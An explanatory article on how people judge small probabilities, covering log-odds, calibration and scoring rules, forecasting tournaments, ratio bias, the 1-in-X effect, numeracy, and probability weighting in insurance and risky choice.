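# Human ability to distinguish small probabilities and forecast rare events

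## What does it mean to be good at small probabilities?

Small probabilities include the chance of a reactor accident, of a rare side effect of a drug, or of a coup in a stable country within the year. A 1% chance means that about one in a hundred similar cases would turn out that way. Probabilities below about 5% or above about 95% are called the tails of the scale. Much of the difficulty in judging them is that large differences are easy to miss. A 0.1% chance is a tenth as large as a 1% chance, but the two numbers look almost alike on paper, and in ordinary speech people call both "very unlikely".

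Being good at small probabilities involves several abilities, and a person can have one without the others. Understanding a small probability means grasping a number that somebody else supplies. A patient who reads that a drug damages the liver of 1 user in 1,000 should see that this is a tenth of the risk from a drug that harms 1 in 100. Producing one means estimating it well unaided, as an intelligence analyst must when a minister asks how likely a coup is. Acting on one means giving it the right weight in a decision. The owner of a $300,000 house faces an average loss of $3,000 a year if the yearly chance of losing the whole house is 1%, but only $300 if it is 0.1%, and should pay a much lower insurance premium in the second case.

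Researchers need different tests for understanding small probabilities, acting on them and estimating them. They can check understanding against arithmetic, and action against the average gains and losses of a person's choices. They check estimates mainly against what happens afterwards, but they have few occurrences of a rare event to check against.

### Odds and log-odds

The distance between 1% and 0.1% depends on the scale. In percentage points the gap is 0.9, slightly less than the gap between 10% and 11%. For some purposes that is the right scale. Among 1,000 people, a 1% risk means nine more expected victims than a 0.1% risk. But a small yearly difference adds up. A town with a 1% chance of a great flood each year has about a 40% chance of at least one in 50 years, if the years are independent. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 5%.

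Probabilities can also be expressed as odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. In base 10, a one-unit change in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by ten.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
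|---|---|---|
| 91% | about 10 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 11% | about 1 to 8 | −0.91 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.0 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 to 999,999 | −6.0 |

On the log-odds scale, 1% and 0.1% are as far apart as 50% and 91%, while 10% and 11% are very close together. The scale extends infinitely in both directions, so nobody could reach a probability of exactly 0% by collecting evidence.

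Log-odds are useful because evidence works by multiplying odds. Suppose an inspector X-rays a weld, and a clean picture is ten times as likely from a sound weld as from a cracked one. If the inspector initially put the chance of a crack at 50%, a clean picture cuts the odds from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 10, or about 9%. If the initial estimate was 1%, the same picture cuts the odds from 1 to 99 down to 1 to 990, or about 0.1%. Going from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes as much evidence as going from 50% to 9%. A person who says 0.1% where a colleague says 1% is in effect claiming to have that much more evidence, or to have read the shared evidence that much better.

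### Calibration, resolution and base rate

Suppose 10 of 1,000 factories burn down in a typical year. The base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, is then 1%. A forecaster who gave each factory a 1% chance of burning down that year would have perfect calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But the forecaster would have no resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The forecasts would not help a fire inspector choose which factories to visit.

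A second forecaster gives each of 100 factories with old wiring a 9% chance of fire, and each of the other 900 a chance of 1 in 900, about 0.11%. Nine fires break out in the old-wiring group and one among the rest. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they have resolution. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, make the same point with rain. In a city where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance every day has good calibration but poor resolution. Perfect resolution would mean predicting 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one.

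If only one of the 1,000 factories burns down, the base rate is 0.1%. A forecaster who gives every factory a 0.1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but again has no resolution. One who gives every factory a 1% chance expected ten fires and saw one. Rates of 1% and 0.1% differ by only nine expected fires per 1,000 factories, and luck alone can shift such small counts, so a serious check needs a great many questions. Events that have never happened are even harder, because their base rate is zero, which is almost never the right forecast.

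### Scoring a forecast

Calibration and resolution describe a whole set of forecasts. To grade a single forecast, researchers use a scoring rule, which turns the stated probability and the outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero or negative. Dropping the minus sign gives the log loss, which, like the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts.

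When a very unlikely event happens, the log loss depends much more than the Brier score on how low the forecast was. A forecaster who had said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and a log loss of 4.6, using natural logarithms. One who had said 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998, which is barely worse, and a log loss of 6.9. For a forecast of one in a million, the Brier score is just under 1 and the log loss is 13.8, and for a forecast of 0% the log loss is infinite.

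Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, but this isn't true of every rule. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) shows that when the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, anyone who thinks an event is less likely than not does best by answering 0%. A forecaster who believes 1% and one who believes 0.1% would then give the same answer. Counting forecasts only as right or wrong, with 50% as the dividing line, also gives 1% and 0.1% the same score.

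The expected penalty for confusing 1% with 0.1% depends on the scoring rule. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, so the error adds (p − q)² to the expected score. Under log loss, the error adds q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| True chance | Stated chance | Expected extra Brier loss | Expected extra log loss |
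|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |

On average, the Brier score penalizes mistaking a 1% chance for 0.1% exactly as much as giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of landing heads, and the penalty is the same for mistaking 0.1% for 1%. Log loss penalizes either tenfold error at least forty times as much as the coin error, and it penalizes forecasting 0.1% when the truth is 1% about twice as much as the reverse. A forecast that is too high adds a small penalty each time the event doesn't happen, while one that is too low adds a large penalty on the rare occasions when it does.

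Even the larger of these penalties is small on any one question, and the Brier penalty nearly disappears when a contest mixes rare events with close calls. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for a 5% event. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a contest with 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about 5% events. A forecaster who predicts the rare-event questions perfectly but only states base rates on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A rival who only states base rates on the rare events, but has enough insight into the coin tosses to lower the score on them from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1 and wins.

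Errors on small probabilities change Brier scores very little compared with the gaps between forecasters in real contests. On ForecastBench, a standing test that compares AI systems with people, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds reported Brier scores of 0.086 for the leading human forecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems. That gap of 0.017 is about 210 times the expected Brier penalty for saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1%, so two forecasters could give probabilities that differ tenfold on every rare event in a contest and finish with almost the same score.

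Calibration can also mislead when there are few questions. Paleka and colleagues take a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask of each whether he will become pope. Giving every cardinal 1% yields perfect calibration, because one in a hundred does. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. One in five of the 10% group became pope and none of the 0.5% group did, so the observer looks poorly calibrated even though the forecast was more useful. Both scoring rules correctly favor the observer, whose average Brier score is 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform 1%, and whose average log loss is 0.032 against 0.056. The log loss falls by more than two fifths and the Brier score by about a seventh, another sign that the log loss depends much more on skill in the tails.

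### Forecasting tournaments

Much of what researchers know about people's probability estimates comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people put probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score them as the answers come in. The best known was run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency. Five research groups forecast world events every day, and IARPA scored them by the Brier rule. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won, and after two years its lead was so large that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups. According to Moore and colleagues, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts for the project in its first three years, on 344 questions such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope.

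Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the victory to training against common errors of judgement, teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, better formulas for combining many people's forecasts, and moving the most accurate people into elite teams. These people, the top 2%, became known as superforecasters. Some members of any such group get in through luck and should be less accurate the next year, but according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

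The project's record is weaker evidence about probabilities near 0% or 100% than its size suggests. Moore and colleagues explain that IARPA wanted hard questions and considered events with a chance below 10% or above 90% too easy. Forecasters did move towards 0% or 100% as a question's closing date approached, but by then they often had fresh news.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked people directly about very unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Over four stages, they forecast catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, along with many shorter-run events. The institute paid them both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's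 forecasts. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million.

Nobody can yet score a forecast about the year 2100, so the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They hoped that skill at this would be an early sign of reliability on distant questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of argument neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. By the middle of 2025 the institute had answers to 38 of the short-run questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential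 Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

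## Do people understand small probabilities that are given to them?

Psychologists test how well people understand a probability they are given by writing it in several forms to see whether people's impressions change, or by raising it tenfold to see whether people notice. Someone who understood the numbers perfectly would react the same way to 1 in 200 and 5 in 1,000, but very differently to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

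### Ratio bias

Ratio bias, which some researchers call denominator neglect, is the habit of judging a chance by the number of cases while giving too little weight to the total they come from. The psychologists Lee Kirkpatrick and Seymour Epstein demonstrated it in 1992 by having people try to draw a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held 1 red bean among 10 and the large bowl 10 among 100, so each gave a 10% chance. People tended to prefer the large bowl. *Innumeracy and incentives* reports that the experimenters also asked participants whether they would pay 10 cents to choose the large bowl, although paying could not improve their odds.

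Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, paid participants $1 each time they drew a red bean from either a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a large bowl with 9 in 100. The large bowl was chosen by 61% of participants, and 40% still chose it when it held only 7 in 100, according to *Innumeracy and incentives*. The participants understood that the odds were against them, but they chose the large bowl because they felt they had a better chance where there were more red beans. The mistake cost them little, on average 1 cent a draw when the large bowl held nine red beans and 3 cents when it held seven.

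Kimihiko Yamagishi reported a more dramatic distortion in 1997, in a study without bets. Participants read death rates for well-known causes of death, some per 100 people and others per 10,000, and rated how risky each cause was. *How to make a risk seem riskier* recounts that people rated cancer as riskier when told that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people (12.86%) than when told that it killed 24.14 out of 100. But Yamagishi's procedure made the denominator easy to forget. Participants learned it only at the start of a session, and the sessions with small and large denominators were seven days apart, according to *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011). Someone who reads a list of bare numerators will naturally judge by them, so the experiment provides little evidence about readers who see both numbers together.

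The way a probability is expressed affects professionals' judgments too. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When the clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. The follow-up paper *Communicating Violence Risk* attributes the difference to people picturing 20 violent patients more easily than a 20% likelihood. Since 20% is not a small probability, applying this result to small probabilities requires extrapolation.

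Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2011), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, doubted that ratio bias matters when people have something to lose. In two experiments, the bias disappeared once they ruled out order effects (the influence of earlier questions on later answers) and made a wrong choice cost participants a noticeable amount of money. They also found no bias when they compared separate groups that each saw only one version of the gamble. The bias therefore seems to reflect a weak preference that appears when the better choice is worth only a cent or two more. This finding may apply less to patients reading a leaflet than to gamblers, since patients aren't paid for reading it correctly.

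### The "1 in X" effect

Health workers often give risks in the form "1 in 200" because it looks simple. Pighin and colleagues suspected that this form also makes risks look larger. In their first experiment, 63 patients of an Italian maternity ward imagined a trip to Kenya. Half read that the risk of catching malaria there was 1 in 200, and half read that it was 5 in 1,000. Both figures equal 0.5%, but the women who read 1 in 200 rated the probability higher and worried more (an average of 5.2 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Both groups thought malaria was equally severe.

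Ratio bias would lead people to make the opposite mistake, because a person who looks mainly at the numerator would find 5 in 1,000 more alarming than 1 in 200. The researchers then varied the disease, the numbers and the participants, always showing each person only one version.

| Risk | Participants | Version and average rating | Version and average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 63 | 1 in 200: 3.8 | 5 in 1,000: 3.1 |
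| Hepatitis A | 80 | 1 in 200: 3.9 | 5 in 1,000: 2.9 |
| Child with Down syndrome (11-point scale) | 100 | 1 in 12: 7.5 | 10 in 120: 6.2 |
| Child with Down syndrome | 66 | 3 in 48: 3.9 | 10 in 160: 3.7 |
| Domestic violence | 87 | 2 in 5: 5.0 | 40 in 100: 4.9 |
| Malaria, with a jar of red and white balls as an analogy | 81 | 1 in 200: 3.7 | 5 in 1,000: 3.1 |

All the other ratings use a seven-point scale. The gap appeared only when the numerator was 1. People gave nearly the same answers for 3 in 48 and 10 in 160, and for 2 in 5 and 40 in 100, which is evidence against a general habit of judging probabilities by their numerators. Describing a jar of balls did not remove the gap, but an array of icons showing the affected people among the healthy ones did.

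In the same figures, people gave a 0.5% risk of hepatitis, written as 1 in 200, an average rating of 3.9. A 6.25% risk of Down syndrome, written as 3 in 48, got the same rating, although it is more than twelve times as likely. The groups and conditions were different, and a reader may reasonably judge "high" against what is usual for each condition. Still, ratings can stay the same across a twelvefold difference in probability, even though changing the form of a number moved them by up to a full point.

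Later work confirmed the 1-in-X effect but found it weaker. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) pooled 11 comparisons with 1,131 participants and found an average gap of 0.42 standard deviations. With a gap that size, about two thirds of the people who read the 1-in-X version would give a rating above the other group's average, compared with half if the format made no difference. Pighin and colleagues' malaria and hepatitis experiments had gaps of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. *1-in-X bias*, by another team, compared people's answers with the true probabilities in five experiments with 975 adults and concluded that the format leads people to overestimate health risks.

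Unlike ratio bias, the 1-in-X effect has held up in a test with money, though the stakes were small. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave 1,039 people in Britain £1 each in a series of online studies. Participants could accept a small certain loss or play a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. When the certain loss was 5 pence, equal to the lottery's average loss, fewer people played if the chance was written as 1 in 20 than as 5 in 100. The gap persisted when the certain loss was 6 pence, so that refusing the lottery cost an extra penny on average, and vanished at 7 pence, when refusing cost an extra two.

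The money studies also weaken the evidence that pictures remove the effect. In one of them, participants saw the complete set of lottery tickets, with the losing ones marked, and still avoided the 1-in-20 version more often. It isn't clear why pictures didn't remove the effect from choices when icons removed it from ratings in a 2011 study.

### Telling tiny risks apart

Most of these experiments hold the probability constant. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman varied it, and their experiments come closest to testing whether people can tell tiny risks apart. Participants read about the fictitious ABC plant on the edge of a New Jersey city, which could release an imaginary chemical called Syntox and kill people living nearby. The chance of such a death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Participants also read the probability of dying in a car accident, for comparison, and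 then answered questions about how risky the plant seemed.

*Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001) reports that people's answers did not distinguish between a 1 in 100,000, a 1 in 1 million and a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed by an industrial plant. Among 10 million people, these risks mean 100 deaths, 10 deaths and 1 death. On the log-odds scale, the highest and the lowest are as far apart as 50% and 99%. The comparison with cars may have helped so little because an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident was then roughly 1 in 7,000, so even the most dangerous version of the plant looked much safer than driving.

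*Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) concludes that people need fairly rich context to be sensitive to differences between small probabilities. A bare statistic about another risk is not enough. People need comparison scenarios that have known probabilities and evoke feelings of risk they already have. As a hypothetical example, a reader might learn that one chemical plant is about as dangerous as a winter drive over a mountain pass, and another about as dangerous as the same drive on a dry, empty road. Most drivers have some feeling for that difference and can apply it to the plants.

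Kunreuther and colleagues explain their results by evaluability, an idea from the psychologist Christopher Hsee. Some attributes are hard to judge alone because people don't know what counts as a high or low value. In Hsee's best-known example, people priced second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, because a torn cover is obviously bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Similarly, a chance of 1 in a million means little to people without another number to compare it with.

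Under this explanation, the experiment shows that participants lacked a sense of how much safer one plant was than another, which they couldn't work out from rating a single plant. Anybody who knows the numerals can say that 1 in 100,000 is a bigger risk than 1 in 10 million, and participants could reasonably have thought that all three plants were very safe.

An experiment from the COVID-19 pandemic supports this reading. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), participants each rated five levels of risk, and their ratings differed reliably between levels regardless of what other information they saw. Those who saw only numbers rated frequencies, such as 10 in 1,000, as riskier than the equivalent percentages at every level. Comparisons reduced this effect. When the researchers added the risks of people of various ages, the gap remained only at the 1% level, and when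 they added a description of an individual person, they found no overall difference between the two formats.

People have little trouble with probabilities they meet in games. Kunreuther and Pauly point out that everyone understands the chance of rolling a 5 with one die, or two 5s with two dice (about 3%). Probabilities of 1% and 0.1% are smaller, and most people have neither familiar games nor much personal experience to help them tell the two apart.

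People can also overlook the probabilities they are given. Kunreuther and Pauly describe a 1997 study by Huber, Wider and Huber in which only 22% of participants asked for probabilities when weighing risky business decisions. In another group, which was given precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned them when explaining their reasoning aloud.

### Numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues (1997), in *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography*, measured it with three questions. They asked how many heads to expect in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, how many of 1,000 people would win a lottery that gives each a 1% chance, and what percentage equals 1 in 1,000. Of the 287 American women who answered, 96% had finished high school, but only 16% got all three right and 30% got none right. The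 lottery and percentage questions test the knowledge needed to tell 1% from 0.1%, so many people who read both figures in a leaflet may not know how many patients in 1,000 each one means.

Isaac Lipkus and colleagues extended the test to 11 questions in 2001. In 2012, Edward Cokely and colleagues developed the harder Berlin Numeracy Test for more educated groups. One of its questions describes a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. Test-takers must find the chance that a poisonous mushroom is red. Among 1,000 mushrooms, 40 of the 200 red ones and 40 of the 800 others would be poisonous, so the answer is 50%. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, about a quarter of adults across member countries scored at or below the lowest level of numeracy.

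In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), Ellen Peters and colleagues tested how much numeracy protects people from the effects described above. They used the 11 questions to split participants into a more numerate half and a less numerate half. Given a choice between a bowl with 9 colored beans in 100 and one with 1 in 10, 33% of the less numerate chose the worse bowl, compared with 5% of the more numerate. In a version of the discharge problem, the less numerate judged a patient more dangerous when the risk was given as a frequency than as a percentage, while the format made no difference to the more numerate.

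Highly numerate people still made some errors. Peters and colleagues also asked some participants to rate a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise no gain or loss. Others rated the same bet with a loss of 5 cents whenever they failed to win. The second bet is strictly worse, yet the more numerate rated it as more attractive, apparently because the 5 cents gave them something against which $9 looked large. This is another example of evaluability. The samples were small, and people with high scores may also be more intelligent or more careful, so the study cannot show that teaching arithmetic would eliminate ratio bias. Being able to convert 1 in a million into 0.0001% also does not give someone a feeling for how small the risk is or whether to worry about it.

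### Competing explanations

The oldest explanation of ratio bias is that people focus on the numerator. Nine red beans are easy to see and imagine, and people notice the other 91 less. This fits the results with the bowls and with Yamagishi's death rates, where the denominator was out of sight. But it wrongly predicts that 5 in 1,000 will seem larger than 1 in 200, and that 10 in 160 will seem larger than 3 in 48.

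Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd offer a broader explanation, called fuzzy-trace theory. In their view, people store both the exact wording of what they read and its rough meaning, or gist, and rely on the gist whenever they can. Chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million have the same gist, that the event could happen but almost certainly won't. That would explain why people rated the chemical plants alike, and why a familiar comparison helped, since it supplies a new gist such as "more dangerous than flying". The theory also attributes ratio bias to how easily people lose track of a total when they compare it with one of its parts, such as the red beans. The gist can also affect how people weight small chances when they make a choice, since someone who takes away "practically never" may ignore a risk that someone who takes away "it could happen" would pay a lot to avoid.

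A third possibility is that people sense numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, so that 10 and 100 feel about as far apart as 100 and 1,000. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others have defended this view of numbers in general. A crude version, in which a person judges a ratio by dividing the logarithm of the numerator by the logarithm of the denominator, reproduces Yamagishi's result. For 1,286 in 10,000 this gives 3.11/4, or 0.78, and for 24.14 in 100 it gives 1.38/2, or 0.69, so the smaller risk seems larger. Under the same rule, 9 beans in 100 seem a better chance than 1 in 10. The rule fails to explain the 1-in-X effect, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and every risk of the form 1 in X should seem negligible.

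If people instead sensed the probability itself on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold step between the chemical plants should have felt as large as the step from 10% to 1%. The ratings did not show this. One could object that a logarithmic sense lets people judge how far apart two probabilities are, but someone rating a single plant sees only one.

None of the three accounts explains why a numerator of 1 should be special. The most promising explanation is that a single affected person is easier to imagine than five, an idea that Pighin and colleagues (2023) credit to Oudhoff and Timmermans. Pighin and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out when the 1-in-X effect will prevail and when ratio bias will. So a writer cannot be sure whether "1 in 1,000" or "10 in 10,000" will seem larger to a reader who sees the two side by side.

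## Do people give rare outcomes too much or too little weight when they choose?

The simplest benchmark for a choice between gambles is expected value, the average result of taking a gamble many times. By that measure, avoiding a 1% chance of losing $200 is worth $2, so someone who pays $8 to avoid it acts as if the chance were 4%. Psychologists use the term "probability weighting" for the gap between a stated probability and the weight it gets in a choice.

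In experiments, people who read the odds of a gamble tend to act as if small chances were larger than they are, while those who learn the odds by trying out the gamble tend to act as if small chances were smaller than they are.

### The weighting function

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Economists found this hard to explain, because someone who dislikes risk should avoid the ticket and someone who likes risk should skip the insurance. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation called prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position and multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight that differs from its probability. If small probabilities get too much weight, both a jackpot and a house fire seem more important than they should.

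Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the weight a formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values of γ raise the weight of small probabilities and reduce the weight of large ones. The researchers estimated γ from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money, and a computer used these choices to find the sure amount that the student considered as good as each gamble. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

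For a 1% chance of a loss, p^γ is 0.01^0.69, or 0.0417, and (1 − p)^γ is 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.051. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 4.0%. The same steps for a 0.1% chance give about 0.84%. The 1% chance is therefore ten times as likely as the 0.1% chance but gets less than five times the weight.

With these weights, the owner of a $300,000 house would pay up to $11,900 a year for full insurance if the yearly chance of losing the house were 1%, and up to $2,500 if it were 0.1%. The owner recognizes that the second risk is smaller, but would pay more than eight times the average loss to insure against it, compared with about four times for the first. These figures ignore the slight curve that prospect theory also gives to the value of money.

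The students' choices largely followed the predicted pattern. When the chance of a gain was 10% or less, 78% of choices favored the gamble over receiving its expected value for certain. When the chance of a loss was that small, 80% favored losing the expected value for certain over gambling. When the chance was 50% or more, most students avoided risk with gains and gambled with losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. All the students received a flat fee regardless of their choices, but Tversky and Kahneman report that paying people according to their choices had made little difference in similar studies.

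This experiment provides little evidence about probabilities as low as 1%, and none about 0.1%. Tversky and Kahneman describe their formula as a reasonably good approximation only between 5% and 95%, and the answers at 1% were erratic. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. Doubling the possible loss more than quadrupled the equivalent sure loss. The fitted formulas for probability and money together imply sure losses of about $5 and $10.

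Other curves fit the middle of the probability scale about as well but differ greatly near 0 and 1. Drazen Prelec proposed one in 1998, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). The table compares Prelec's curve, using a typical α of 0.65, with Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses.

| Probability | Tversky and Kahneman's weight | Prelec's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% | 17% | 18% |
| 5% | 11% | 13% |
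| 1% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 3.0% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0072% | 0.40% |

Both curves give a 5% chance a weight of roughly twice its probability. For a chance of one in a million, Tversky and Kahneman's weight is 72 times the probability and Prelec's is about 4,000 times. Data on choices only at probabilities between 5% and 95% would provide little basis for preferring either figure.

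Kahneman and Tversky did not expect a smooth curve to describe how people weight probabilities near zero. In 1979 they wrote that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them, and in 1992 they repeated that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

### Insurance against unlikely losses

In insurance experiments, some people gave rare losses too much weight and others gave them too little. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with the chance of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

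The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%. The bids split in the same way and stayed split through 50 rounds. Practice may have helped so little because it gave people little experience of losses. At 1% a round, there is a 61% chance that 50 rounds pass without a loss.

When people are split like this, the average weight may not describe any of them. Suppose half of the participants pay nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, which implies that they give that chance no weight, and the other half pay $1.60, which implies a weight of 4%. The average payment is 80 cents, which implies a weight of 2%.

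The split also appears when large sums are at stake. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, an insurance experiment with very small probabilities, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Participants given vague probabilities instead of exact ones were less likely to refuse to pay, and those who would pay offered more. The probabilities of most real disasters are vague, so experiments that give exact odds may understate how much people would pay for protection.

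In laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. They suggested that people may neglect rare losses, taking no protection at all when the probability falls below some threshold. Another explanation they offered, which doesn't involve neglect, is that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so large losses seem less bad in proportion to their size. Theil reports in *To Insure or not to Insure* that the preference for insuring small losses was somewhat weaker in later studies. But *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets*, a review of how consumers buy insurance, lists among their departures from standard economic theory an enthusiasm for covering small financial risks, a taste for low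 deductibles and the split over catastrophe insurance.

People who refuse to insure against a disaster may still think it possible. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that finding out the probability of a rare event takes time and effort, and that many people reasonably decide not to bother. For example, a homeowner may guess that the yearly chance of a flood destroying a $300,000 house is around 1 in 10,000, an average loss of $30 a year. If checking the flood maps and comparing policies takes a day, ignoring the subject may seem sensible, but the guess may be badly wrong without the homeowner ever finding out.

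At the other extreme, people who fear an outcome may pay almost as much to avoid a small chance of it as a large one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and largely disregard how likely it is. In a well-known 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants said how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid various risks. The median was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. A shock has no market price to anchor people's answers, which may explain part of the difference.

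Vivid causes can also lead people to break the basic rules of probability. In a study of hypothetical insurance purchases, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993, *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*) found that consumers would pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for flight insurance that covered death from any cause, even though the second policy also covers terrorism.

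### Learning the odds from experience

Lottery tickets and medicine leaflets state the odds, but people usually have to learn from experience how often a hard disk fails or a short cut goes wrong. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared these two ways of learning the odds. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles for real money. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, each producing a random outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play once for money. The table shows the choices with the rarest outcomes, with payoffs in points worth 2 cents each.

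| Gamble with a rare outcome | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

The students who had sampled avoided small chances of a large prize and accepted small chances of a large loss, as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight. Across all six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, but later studies confirmed that there is a difference, though a smaller one. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices and found an average gap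 of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. When people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer.

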